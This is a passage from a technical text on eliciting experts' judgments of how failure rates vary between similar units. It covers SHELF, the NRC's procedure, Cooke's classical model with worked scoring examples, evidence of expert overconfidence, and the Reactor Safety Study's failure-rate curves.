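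Seeking agreement can also make a group overconfident, which psychologists call groupthink. O'Hagan recommends comparing the group's distribution with the experts' private ones and asking for a justification if it is narrower. This check worked for the pump panel, but it can be hard to interpret, because discussion should narrow a distribution when it exposes mistakes, as it did with the factory tests, and a group can always find reasons afterwards. The check also cannot detect an error that all the experts share. If all four had mistaken chance variation in short records for real differences, both their private distributions and the agreed one would have been wrong.

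O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts have never failed to agree on RIO's distribution. He counts this in SHELF's favour, and it does show that the method is workable. But it may also mean that people find it easy to agree on what an imaginary person would believe. He replies that a formula for averaging experts' distributions produces one that nobody holds, whereas RIO's at least represents the beliefs of an imaginable person.

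The most serious objection is that nobody has shown SHELF to be accurate. O'Hagan says it is impossible to tell which of the leading protocols is best. A proper test would randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and have them judge many quantities in their own field whose true values later became known. He considers such a test impractical, but calls the area neglected and in need of new ideas. A test on spread would be harder still, because the true value of R depends on the long-run rates of dozens of units. Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their measured performance, is the main rival for people who find this lack of evidence unacceptable.

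### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version

In November 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its own general procedure, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255). It adapts methods that the NRC first used for earthquake hazards. The procedure has ten steps and resembles SHELF in its general approach, with a shared dataset, training, a pilot and face-to-face argument.

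The main difference is who produces the final distribution. Four to six "proponent" experts make and defend judgments, but a separate team of technical integrators combines the results. The NRC does not require consensus. The integrators aim to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, so a minority opinion that survives challenge should remain visible. With the pump panel, they would have had to decide whether the designer's low figure was a defensible answer to the question or an answer to a different question. They would also have had to treat disagreement between experts as uncertainty about τ, not as additional variation among the pumps.

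The NRC's process is also larger than SHELF's, with up to three recommended workshops and independent peer reviewers who follow the project from start to finish. A smaller pilot, on valve leaks that could let reactor coolant escape, was close to the scale of a SHELF workshop. Six experts gave individual interviews by video and then held one group meeting.

Two NRC practices would improve a SHELF workshop on spread with little extra work. The NRC asks the panel how long its results will remain valid and what should prompt an update. A change of maintenance contractor at half the plants could alter τ without changing the typical failure rate much, and nobody would think to look for a change in τ. The NRC also devotes its first workshop to the data and doesn't let the proponents offer judgments there. The statistician's short records and the designer's clean water would probably have come up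 at such a meeting, before anyone had written down a value of R to defend.

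## Scoring experts' judgments of spread with Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Each expert answers the questions the analyst cares about, along with seed questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. A formula then gives the experts who did well on the seed questions more weight in the panel's answer. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how well the true answers to the seed questions support it.

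### From three percentiles to one distribution

Hanea and Nane (2021) describe the steps in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Each expert works alone, usually in an interview, and gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every quantity. The percentiles divide the possible values into four bands, to which she assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If her percentiles are right, the true values should fall into the bands in roughly those proportions over many seeds.

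The calibration score measures how far they depart from that. With M seeds, a share sᵢ of true values in band i and an expected share pᵢ, the discrepancy is

D = 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where an empty band adds nothing. If the expert's percentiles are right and the seeds are independent, D follows approximately a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that chance alone would produce a D at least as large as hers. A score near zero means that bad luck is not a believable excuse.

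Suppose there are 10 seeds and the true values fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 into the four bands. Each outer band adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277 to the sum and each inner band adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The total is 0.311. D is 20 times that, or 6.2, which gives a score of about 0.10. The last column of the table gives the same probability without the chi-square approximation, found by counting every way ten true values can fall into the bands.

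| True values in the four bands | D | Calibration score | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |

The approximation is poor with 10 seeds, but it rarely changes the order of the experts, and small differences in score mean little anyway. Hanea and Nane treat any score above about 0.05 as good and advise against reading much into differences above that level. They compare two experts who gave identical 5th and 95th percentiles on 10 seeds. One scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because four of the first expert's medians exactly matched the true values and the formula counts an exact match as falling in the lower band.

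An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The analyst takes the full range of the panel's answers, extends it by 10% at each end, and spreads a background distribution evenly over it. If rᵢ is the share of that background in band i, the information score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), and the analyst averages these scores over the questions.

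An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. The table shows three invented experts, each with 10 seed questions, and its second row gives each expert's typical answer about a ratio. The background distribution is uniform on a log scale from 1 to 100.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 1, 4 |
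| 90% range when her median is 10 | 3 to 33 | 5 to 20 | 7 to 14 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.000005 |
| Information score | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.37 |
| Weight | 77% | 23% | 0.002% |

Expert C is the most precise but has almost no influence. Cooke and Goossens (1999) designed the scores to work this way. In *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, they report that with 20 seeds and five experts, calibration scores typically vary over four orders of magnitude, while information scores seldom vary by more than a factor of 3. Information therefore matters mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated.

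The analyst also sets a cut-off, and experts whose calibration falls below it get no weight. Without some cut-off, stating their true beliefs would not necessarily earn experts their highest expected weight in the long run. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each possible value, scores the resulting combined distribution on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the highest product. In the table, this amounts to choosing between A and B together and A alone.

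The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' probability densities. Averaging their percentiles is easier, but *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) calls it a common and severe mistake. If one expert's 90% range for R is 2 to 4 and another's is 20 to 40, averaging the ends gives 11 to 22, a range both experts consider very unlikely to contain R. Averaging the densities keeps some probability around each expert's answer. Excalibur, a free program, does all these calculations.

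### Seed questions about spread

Seeds about typical failure rates are plentiful, but using them to weight experts' judgments about spread is risky. Hanea and Nane argue that seeds should have exactly the same format as the questions of interest. They cite two studies that found a negative relationship between experts' skill at giving percentiles for single quantities and their skill at judging how quantities depend on one another. Neither study concerned spread, so this is only suggestive, but an engineer can know one plant's pumps well, give excellent ranges for a typical rate, and have no idea how plants differ.

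General-knowledge seeds are even worse. Cooke and Goossens describe an experiment in which teachers at a technical school did better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information, but no better on general knowledge. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, makes the same point about a panel that estimated how often reactor pipes break. The panel had been overconfident on almanac questions, but he did not think this showed they would be overconfident about pipes.

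So a seed question about spread should concern a group of units whose spread somebody has measured well. The analyst might ask, "Among these 30 pumps, what is the ratio of the highest failure rate to the lowest?" Thirty is convenient because the gap between the highest and lowest of 30 draws from a normal distribution averages 4.09 standard deviations, close to the 3.92 that defines R. Answers to the seed question and the real question are therefore nearly comparable.

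Asking about 30 named pumps also separates variability from uncertainty, because the expert has to describe how the pumps differ. Even professional models can fail to separate the two. Cooke and Goossens note that nuclear accident models use one speed for radioactive particles settling on any pasture, although the speed can differ tenfold between species of grass.

#### When the true spread is an estimate

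Ordinary seed questions have known answers, but a spread has to be estimated from records, and short records exaggerate it, as they did for the statistician on the pump panel. Suppose 30 pumps all have a true failure rate of 1% and each has a record of 400 demands, so each is expected to fail four times. In about 43% of such groups, at least one pump will have no failures, making the ratio of the highest observed rate to the lowest infinite. With 2,500 demands per pump, chance still produces a ratio of about 2.3. If the pumps' true rates differ with a τ of 0.5, however, chance raises the typical ratio in records of that length only from 7.7 to about 9, which is tolerable.

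Errors in the measured spread do the most harm to the scores of the most knowledgeable experts. If 30 pumps have a true τ of 0.5 and about four failures each, the analyst's estimate of τ still has a standard error of roughly 23% after the part due to chance is subtracted. Suppose a vague expert gives 90% ranges for τ about as wide as the pump panel's agreed distribution in the SHELF example (0.30 to 0.83). About 19% of the measured values would fall outside such ranges, instead of 10%. That is about two misses in ten seeds, and the expert could still get the best possible score. For an equally well-calibrated but more knowledgeable expert, whose range is 0.41 to 0.61, about 45% would fall outside, and four misses in ten could lower the score to 0.10. With 25 failures per pump, the standard error is about 8%, and the miss rates are 11% for the vague expert and 17% for the knowledgeable one.

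The main remedy is to use only groups with long records, and 25 failures per unit is a reasonable target. The analyst can also ask about the ratio in the records themselves, which is known exactly, but the experts then have to allow for chance in their heads. A third option is to repeat the scoring many times, each time drawing new values for the true spreads from their error distributions, and see whether the experts' ranking changes. If it does, the seeds aren't good enough to support unequal weights.

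#### How many, and which

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when there are up to 35 questions of interest and the workshop lasts at least a day, but they describe these numbers as based on experience rather than proper studies. Cooke and Goossens give 10 to 30 as typical and note that, even with 20, removing a single seed may change an expert's calibration score by a factor of 2. A minimum of 15 is hard to meet for spread because it requires 15 groups of perhaps 30 units, or 450 machines with long records, when the analyst has turned to experts because data are scarce.

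The analyst will probably have to take seed questions from adjacent subjects, as is often the case. Hanea and Nane rank seeds by whether they come from the subject itself or an adjacent one, and by whether the answer lies in the future or the past. The best seeds are about the subject itself and have future answers, because no expert can have seen those answers. In a study of a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, the analysts used questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. For a new pump, the equivalents would be questions about an older pump at the same plants and other machinery from the same manufacturer.

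An analyst who has too few seeds can't get enough by splitting one group into many questions. In *Expert Judgment in the Uncertainty Analysis of Dike Ring Failure Frequency*, Cooke and Slijkhuis had 47 seeds from a study of Dutch flood defences, but six or seven often came from one measuring station, so an expert who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about the rest. They therefore recalculated the scores as though there were only nine independent seeds, which they regard as a lower bound. One expert's calibration score was 0.0001 with 47 seeds and 0.30 with nine. Fifteen spreads from one company's maintenance database would have the same weakness.

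Three practical points are particular to spread.

- The background distribution for the information score should be even on a log scale. Suppose one expert's 90% range for R is 2 to 4 and another's is 20 to 40. They are equally precise in relative terms, and with a log background from 1 to 100 both get an information score of about 1.4. With a background that is even in R itself, the scores are 3.4 and 1.2. The first expert gets nearly three times the weight for the same calibration, merely for believing that the units are alike. Hanea and Nane's rule of thumb, to use the log background when answers span more than four orders of magnitude, would miss this.
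- R can't be less than 1, and an expert who thinks the units may be identical will want to give 1 as her 5th percentile. The model needs three different percentiles that don't coincide with a physical limit. Analysts usually shift such answers by a tiny amount, but it is better to ask her again, because she may be expressing real probability that the spread is zero.
- The evidence dossier must not contain the answers to the seeds. With spread this is easy to get wrong, since a table of failures by pump gives away the ratio to anyone who looks for it.

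### Failure frequencies, and questions that need converting back

Analysts have used the classical model for failure frequencies, but usually to estimate their level and causes, not the spread between units. Cooke and Jager (1998), in *A Probabilistic Model for the Failure Frequency of Underground Gas Pipelines*, combined historical data with the judgments of 15 experts from eight countries. Their model gives failures per kilometre per year based on the characteristics of the pipe and its surroundings. Analysts can also handle differences between units this way, by explaining them with known characteristics and using τ only for the remaining variation.

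Liander, a later study of cast-iron gas mains with 11 experts and 10 seeds, is in the collection that Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. The best expert, judged by the product of the two scores, had a calibration score that rounds to 0.00. The equal-weight average of all 11 experts scored 0.23, and the best performance-weighted combination scored 0.68. The 0.68 is inflated because the same seeds determined the weights, but the 0.23 does not have this bias. Experts whose ranges are too narrow can still make a decent panel if they are wrong in different directions.

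In the dike study, the experts were wrong in the same direction. The 17 experts gave ranges for the difference between real water levels and those predicted by a computer model, Zwendl. Fifteen of them put their median at zero. At one station, five of the six measured differences were positive, up to 0.57 metres, and many lay above the experts' 95th percentiles. The engineers had assumed that the model was properly calibrated, but nobody had calibrated the simplified version then in use. The engineers considered this discovery the most important result of the study.

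The dike seeds also suggest a different way to test judgments of spread. Each expert gave one range for "an arbitrary water level", and the analysts compared it with measurements from several occasions. For pumps, the expert could give percentiles for the failure rate of one pump drawn at random from a named group, and the analyst could check them against every pump in the group. But as Zwendl showed, the true values may fall outside the expert's range because its centre is wrong, and the calibration score doesn't separate that from a spread that is too small. It would be better to ask for percentiles of the ratio of a random pump's rate to the group's median. The pumps in one group would still count as fewer seeds than there are pumps, since they all share a single τ.

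Cooke and Goossens give two rules for elicitation. Questions should be only about things that somebody could in principle observe, and they should use terms that match how the experts think. Quantities like these satisfy the first rule. Asking about a parameter like τ would break both, so the analyst asks about observable quantities and then works back to a distribution for the parameters, a step called probabilistic inversion.

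For models of nuclear accidents, Cooke and Goossens asked experts about measurable quantities rather than model parameters. The width of a drifting plume grows with distance x as a × xᵇ, but a and b are hard to judge directly, and the units of a depend on the value of b. So the experts gave percentiles for the width at several distances. For radioactive material sinking through soil, the model's parameters are rates of transfer between layers, so the experts judged how long half of the material would take to pass below each depth.

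When an answer depends on τ alone, as R does, a formula is enough, because the 5th percentile of R converts directly to the 5th percentile of τ. Answers that depend on several parameters at once need inversion. Suppose an expert gives 0.5%, 1% and 2% as her percentiles for the median pump among 80, and 1.5%, 3% and 6% for the third-worst. The second quantity depends on both the median and τ, so the analyst uses inversion as follows.

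1. She draws many thousands of pairs, each a median and a τ, from a deliberately broad distribution.
2. For each pair she calculates the rate of the third-worst pump, which is close to the median times exp(1.96 τ).
3. She reweights the pairs so that 5% of the weight lies below the expert's 5th percentile for the median pump, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, and so on.
4. She does the same for the third-worst pump, which disturbs the previous step slightly, and alternates until both sets of percentiles hold.

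The weighted pairs then form a joint distribution for the typical rate and the spread. If the weights never converge, either the answers contradict each other or the model is wrong.

Inversion can also reveal beliefs that the expert didn't know she had expressed. Her two ranges are equally wide in relative terms. If τ were uncertain and unrelated to the median, her range for the third-worst pump would be wider than her range for the median pump, because it would include uncertainty about both τ and the median. Her answers are therefore consistent only if τ tends to be smaller when the median is higher. The designer on the pump panel believed this and could explain why. This expert may just have doubled and halved both numbers, so the analyst should ask her whether she believes it too.

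When there are several experts, Cooke and Goossens combine their answers about observable quantities before converting them, so the weights apply to what the experts judged.

### How well the weights have worked

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, with 516 experts, on subjects ranging from volcanoes to airport safety and child health insurance. None is described as covering the spread between similar units, so their results are evidence about the method in general.

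The simplest comparison uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. Colson and Cooke did this for the first 33 of these studies, scoring each set of weights by calibration times information, and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. The score for performance weights was 3.4 times higher on average. This shows little, because anything fitted to the seed questions should do well on them.

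Cross-validation is the fairer test. With 10 seeds, the analysts choose 8, calculate the weights from those, score both combinations on the other 2, and repeat for all 45 possible choices. Performance weights scored better in 42 of the 49 studies, by an average factor of 1.63. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about twice in ten million trials.

That advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. The average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues call this a modest penalty, more than made up by the gain in information, which is reasonable because both scores are far above 0.05. But the test is lenient toward narrow distributions. Two seeds can hardly show that a range is too tight, so the calibration score has little room to fall, while the information score counts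 in full. Colson and Cooke correctly reply that the loss of statistical power affects both combinations equally, but an overconfident combination benefits more from a weak test than a cautious one does.

Earlier cross-validations gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke recount that Clemen, who first raised the question, left out one seed at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in 9, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng did the same with 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then with 40 and found none. Colson and Cooke object that this procedure is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 0.8 probability of heads, another gives it 0.2, and the coin has come up heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the combination gives tails a probability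 of only 0.32 when it is tested on a tail. Leaving out a head lowers the probability of heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, the combination looks a hundred times worse than it is. The example uses a simpler weighting rule than Cooke's, but it is a convincing reason to remove seeds in larger groups.

Equal weights make sense if the experts in a panel differ only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the experts' answers to each seed among imaginary experts, which removed any lasting skill, and repeating this 1,000 times per study. If skill didn't matter, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The differences between experts are therefore generally real, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that rejecting pure luck for all 49 panels would be a mistake in about a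 fifth of them. Panels with more seeds showed the differences more clearly.

Showing that the weights in a particular study are right is harder. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not a specific set of weights.

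### When to prefer equal weights

Cooke and Goossens treat equal weights as the default when there is nothing better, and for spread there often won't be. With six or eight usable seeds, the weights would depend heavily on which groups happened to have long records. They may also exclude most of the panel. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best performance-weighted combination was the same as the best single expert. A study of volcanic hazards on Tristan da Cunha invited 18 people, and its final result was the opinion of one. Relying on one expert may be defensible for a quantity that one person can know well, but R for a whole group is unlikely to be one, because each expert has usually seen a different part of the group.

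Performance weights also don't help much when the whole panel is poorly calibrated. Only 133 of the 516 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, although most panels had at least one or two. When everyone scores far below that, the formula can give all the weight to an expert who is poor but slightly better than the others, so Hanea and Nane advise using equal weights. In Cooke and colleagues' data, performance weights had an advantage of a factor of 2.1 on panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, but only 1.2 on the other panels.

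Critics of equal weights usually object that the combined distribution becomes very wide as the panel grows, and that one extreme expert has a large effect. To limit these problems, the NRC's pipe-break panel, whose estimates of small frequencies sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, took geometric means instead of ordinary averages. Brothers thought this a reasonable compromise, since one outlier would have determined an ordinary average. Experts' medians for R could be combined the same way, but this would give only a central value. Colson and Cooke warn against taking geometric means of whole distributions, because this concentrates probability where the experts overlap.

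A sensible rule for spread would be to use performance weights only with about 15 good seeds from reasonably independent groups, and to check that removing any one seed or expert leaves the answer much the same. With fewer seeds, the analyst can use equal weights and still score the combined distribution. If eight out of ten true spreads fall outside its 90% ranges, she can widen the panel's answer to correct for overconfidence that discussion among the experts would not have revealed.

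The validation studies described here don't settle the choice between Cooke's model and SHELF, because they compare two formulas for combining private judgments, whereas SHELF uses a distribution that the panel agrees on after discussion. A SHELF facilitator could produce some evidence by having the panel agree on distributions for several seed spreads and scoring them as though the group were one more expert. At about an hour per seed, ten seeds would add more than a day to the workshop, but five would be practical. Five couldn't distinguish a good panel from a fair one, but if three of the five true spreads lay outside the group's 90% ranges, the odds against a well-calibrated panel missing that many by chance would be more than 100 to 1.

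## Evidence that experts understate spread

Experts can be overconfident about failure rates in two ways. They may give too narrow a range for one unknown quantity, such as the failure rate of a particular pump, so that the true value falls outside the range more often than they expect. Or they may think the pumps in a group are more alike than they are, and so underestimate the between-unit spread τ. Psychologists have a great deal of evidence for the first mistake, but there is much less evidence for the second. In the early 1980s, some reactor analysts widened their estimates of spread to allow for the first mistake.

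In one example of an expert understating spread, Alhussain and Oakley's translator raised his estimate of the standard deviation by nearly a fifth on reflection. Larger studies, however, have mostly asked people to estimate single numbers rather than how much a quantity varies.

### Ranges for a single quantity

Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed this research for the NRC, which expected to need expert judgment about a proposed nuclear waste repository. Many of the experiments asked students almanac questions, whose answers can be looked up. In the best-known experiment, Alpert and Raiffa asked business students for their quartiles and extreme percentiles for a series of quantities. Half of the true values should have fallen between the quartiles, but only about 33% did. One group also gave 1st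 and 99th percentiles, and 46% of the true values fell outside that range instead of the expected 2%.

If the errors follow a normal distribution around the students' medians, the first result means that the ranges should have been 1.6 times as wide, and the second means 3.1 times as wide. The students understated the tails much more than the middle, so no single factor would have corrected their answers.

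Alpert and Raiffa asked other groups for extreme values in different ways. One group gave the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles, another the lowest and highest possible values, and a third values that would be astonishingly low or high. Their ranges missed 40%, 47% and 38% of the true values, respectively. People seem to have much the same range in mind whatever the facilitator calls it, as O'Hagan found when he asked about taxis to Heathrow. An analyst therefore can't get a wide enough range simply by asking for a more extreme one.

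Telling people how they did helps more. Winkler and colleagues' review includes four experiments in which people answered again after feedback or training (Alpert and Raiffa; Pickhardt and Wallace; Schaefer and Borcherding; Lichtenstein and Fischhoff).

| Experiment | Inside the quartiles, before and after (should be 50%) | Outside the extreme range, before and after (should be 2% or less) |
|---|---|---|
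| Alpert and Raiffa | 34%, then 44% | 34%, then 19% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, first set | 39%, then 49% | 32%, then 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, second set | 30%, then 45% | 46%, then 24% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, first method | 23%, then 38% | 39%, then 12% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, second method | 16%, then 48% | 50%, then 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | 32%, then 37% | 41%, then 40% |

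The gains are large in most rows, but even the best-trained group missed three times as many values as it should have. Feedback may help even more with spread, because engineers almost never find out how much the failure rates in a group varied.

The evidence on which percentiles to ask for first is less clear. SHELF starts with the ends of the range to counter overconfidence, and Winkler and colleagues recommend the same. But their review includes an experiment by Selvidge in which people were better calibrated when they gave the central percentiles first. Her subjects did unusually well overall, with ranges that missed only 7 to 10% of the true values when they should have missed 2%. One experiment isn't enough to overturn the usual advice, but it suggests that the advice is based more on reasoning about anchors than on data.

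Studies also disagree about whether to ask for percentiles or for probabilities of fixed intervals. Murphy and Winkler had weather forecasters predict maximum and minimum temperatures. Those who gave percentiles were very well calibrated, while those who gave probabilities for fixed intervals around their median were rather poorly calibrated. In a laboratory experiment by Seaver and colleagues, the share of surprises ranged from 5% to 34% across five ways of asking. Winkler and colleagues suspect that some of the better results occurred because the values chosen by the experimenters hinted at where the answers lay.

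One simple remedy is to ask experts why their estimates might be wrong. When Koriat and colleagues asked people to list reasons for and against their answers, nearly all of the improvement came from the reasons against. In a workshop on pumps, the facilitator could ask each expert why the failure rates might differ more than she has said, and then why they might differ less.

### Are experts any better than students?

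Sometimes they are. The table shows some of the professional groups in the review, and its last column gives the factor by which their ranges should have been wider, again assuming normal errors.

| Experts and subject | Should have fallen outside | Fell outside | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten space scientists, reliability of space systems | 10% | 44% | 2.1 |
| Eleven specialists, dispersion of material in the atmosphere | 10% | 37% | 1.8 |
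| Weather forecasters, temperature and rain up to five days ahead | 2% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Weather forecasters, maximum and minimum temperatures | 25% | 21% | 0.9 |
| Auditors, figures checked against real audits | 2% | 7% | 1.3 |

The space scientists are the group closest to the subject of failure rates. Cooke asked each of them eight questions about the reliability of space systems, using data they could not have seen, and 35 of the 80 answers missed the true value. All eleven dispersion specialists failed Cooke's calibration test, but he warned that the test was too harsh because their 36 questions were not independent. In a companion study of how particles settle on surfaces, three of the four experts were well calibrated. The auditors may have been underconfident, because 64% of the true values fell between their quartiles, compared with the 50% expected from well-calibrated experts.

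Experts seem to understate spread even when they have a great deal of information. Hynes and VanMarcke gave seven experts the geological data, test drillings and measurements for a highway embankment across tidal marshes north of Boston, and asked them to predict how much more fill the clay would bear before the embankment failed. It failed after another 18.7 feet, outside the ranges of four of the seven.

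In a Swedish experiment, 72 people gave probabilities for five classes of change in share prices over the next two weeks. The statisticians did best and the bankers did worst, by a wide margin. Of the 72 participants, 69 would have scored better if they had given each class the same probability every time.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that practice and evaluation matter more than expertise alone. Weather forecasters repeat the same task daily, learn the outcome the next day and are rewarded for accuracy. Reliability engineers usually have none of these advantages.

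Newer evidence that experts understate spread is less direct. Only about a quarter of the experts in Cooke and colleagues' 49 studies had believable calibration scores, though some of the others may have given ranges that were in the wrong place rather than too narrow.

### What narrow ranges imply about τ

Suppose an engineer gives a range for the failure rate of one pump. The range has to cover both her uncertainty about the group's typical rate (σ) and the differences between pumps (τ), so the total standard deviation on the log scale is √(σ² + τ²). Suppose hers is 0.6, from a σ of 0.33 and a τ of 0.5, but her actual errors have a standard deviation of 1.2, twice as large.

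There are two simple explanations. Her τ may be correct while her σ should have been 1.09, because she knew much less about the typical rate than she thought. Or her σ may be correct while her τ should have been 1.15, which would put R at about 92 instead of 7. Checking one pump in each of many groups can't distinguish between these explanations, because the expected proportion of misses is the same under both, but checking many pumps in one group can. Most of those pumps' failure rates will fall on the same side of her estimate if σ was too small, as the water levels did in the Dutch dike study, and on both sides if τ was too small.

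People tend to give ranges that are too narrow for single quantities, and τ is itself an unknown quantity, so an expert's range for τ is probably too narrow as well. The problem may be worse for τ than for an ordinary failure rate, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found, using 500 general-knowledge questions, that overconfidence grows with difficulty. But widening her range for τ doesn't change her middle estimate, and the almanac experiments don't suggest that this estimate is too low.

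Experts might also understate spread without any psychological bias, because an engineer who knows only five pumps has seldom seen the extremes. If log failure rates follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of five pumps' log rates, calculated around their own average, is smaller than the whole group's about 71% of the time and is typically about 0.82 of it. With ten pumps, it is smaller about 65% of the time and typically about 0.91 of the group's.

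Chance failures have the opposite effect, as they did for the statistician on the pump panel. Suppose that the true τ is 0.5 and that the engineer treats her five pumps' observed failure rates as their true rates. If each pump has failed about four times, chance raises the apparent spread to 0.71 and the small number of pumps lowers it to about 0.58, so she slightly overstates τ. If each pump has failed about 25 times, chance adds very little, and she understates τ at about 0.44.

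Whether an expert understates spread may therefore depend on where her experience comes from. An expert who knows a few machines well will tend to think machines are alike, while one who has seen many short records will tend to think they differ a lot. A blanket correction for overconfidence would improve the first expert's estimate and worsen the second's.

### How the Reactor Safety Study drew its curves

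The longest-running argument about expert spread comes from nuclear power. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. According to Nuclear News (2021), he proposed to add up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures, which required failure rates for a very large number of parts. The result was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400).

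The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains where the study's failure rates came from. The results had to apply to 100 reactors, so the analysts wanted a curve for each type of component showing how its failure rate varied from plant to plant.

1. They collected published failure rates from the Department of Defense, NASA, general industry and the nuclear plants then running.
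2. They plotted the values for each component and laid a range over them that covered about 90% of the points. People with experience of reliability work and nuclear plants decided how much weight each point deserved.
3. They rounded each end of the range to the nearest half power of ten, so that every end is a 1 or a 3 followed by a power of ten.
4. They treated the ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution.

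For a diesel generator failing to start, the range was 1 failure in 100 demands to 1 in 10. The two ends are 3.29 standard deviations apart on the log scale, so τ is ln 10 / 3.29, or 0.70, and R is about 16. Most of the study's ranges covered one to two powers of ten, which gives τ between 0.70 and 1.40 and R between about 16 and 240.

It is hard to say whether these curves were too narrow or too wide to describe the variation among plants. Each published value was usually an average over many machines, and averages vary less than single machines do. If each source averaged ten pumps, the spread among the averages would be only about a third of the spread among individual pumps. But some sources came from settings very unlike a commercial reactor, including the chemical industry and test equipment that ran in hot liquid sodium, and those differences would have made the curves too wide.

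Rounding added more uncertainty, because it could move each end of a range by a factor of up to 1.8. A range recorded as tenfold could have been anywhere from about threefold to about thirtyfold before rounding, which corresponds to a τ between 0.35 and 1.05. This imprecision matters a good deal to anyone who later reads a τ off the curve. It mattered little in the study itself, which needed results accurate only to about a power of ten and found that its calculations barely changed if the range covered 85% or 95% of the points instead of 90%.

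The curves were also meant to represent both variation from plant to plant and imprecision in the data. Each curve therefore mixed variability with uncertainty from the beginning, and a critic who found one too narrow could have meant that it understated either.

The study compared its ranges with plant experience, using 303 relevant failures reported by the 17 plants that had operated throughout 1972. For pumps, valves, diesels and other parts, it calculated one average rate across all 17 plants and checked that the rate was consistent with the range. Agreement with an average can show that a range is in the right place, but not that it has the right width.

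The authors also wrote that the variation they observed between plants was "not inconsistent with the final range widths". That was a weak test. The 303 failures average about 18 per plant for all component types combined. If a tenth of them involved pumps, each plant would have had about two pump failures, and chance alone would make the plants' pump records differ with a relative standard deviation of about 0.7, the same as the τ of a tenfold range.

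### Broadening the curves, and Martz's objection

Later analysts used distributions of this kind as a starting point for estimating failure rates at particular plants. *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies* (Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues, 1980) suggested ways to derive a general distribution for a component from the literature and then update it, by Bayes' theorem, with one plant's own data. The wider the general distribution, the more the plant's data can change it.

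In several risk assessments of nuclear plants, analysts then broadened the 1975 curves before using them. According to *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* (Martz, 1984), they did this to compensate for problems such as "overvaluation bias", experts' tendency to trust their own estimates too much. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment.) The usual method kept the ends of each range but put 20% of the probability beyond each end instead of 5%, so the old 5th and 95th percentiles became the 20th and 80th. In one case reported in the paper's abstract, the most Martz could justify was 12%.

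The difference between 12% and 20% sounds small. The next table shows what each does to a curve, with the median held constant.

| Probability beyond each end | τ | R | Mean rate divided by median rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original range tenfold* | | | |
| 5% (the 1975 curve) | 0.70 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 12% (Martz's maximum in one case) | 0.98 | 47 | 1.6 |
| 20% (the usual broadening) | 1.37 | 213 | 2.5 |
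| *Original range hundredfold* | | | |
| 5% | 1.40 | 240 | 2.7 |
| 12% | 1.96 | 2,200 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 2.74 | 45,000 | 42 |

Treating an expert's bounds as the 20th and 80th percentiles, instead of the 5th and 95th, almost doubles τ. For a component whose bounds differ by a factor of 100, the broadened curve implies that the worst plants fail 45,000 times as often as the best, which is hard to believe of similar machines under the same regulator. It also makes the mean failure rate 16 times larger without any new failures, because the mean of a lognormal distribution depends heavily on its upper tail. A curve this wide discards most of the information that the analyst set out to borrow from other plants' records, even if someone calculating risk may call the higher mean cautious.

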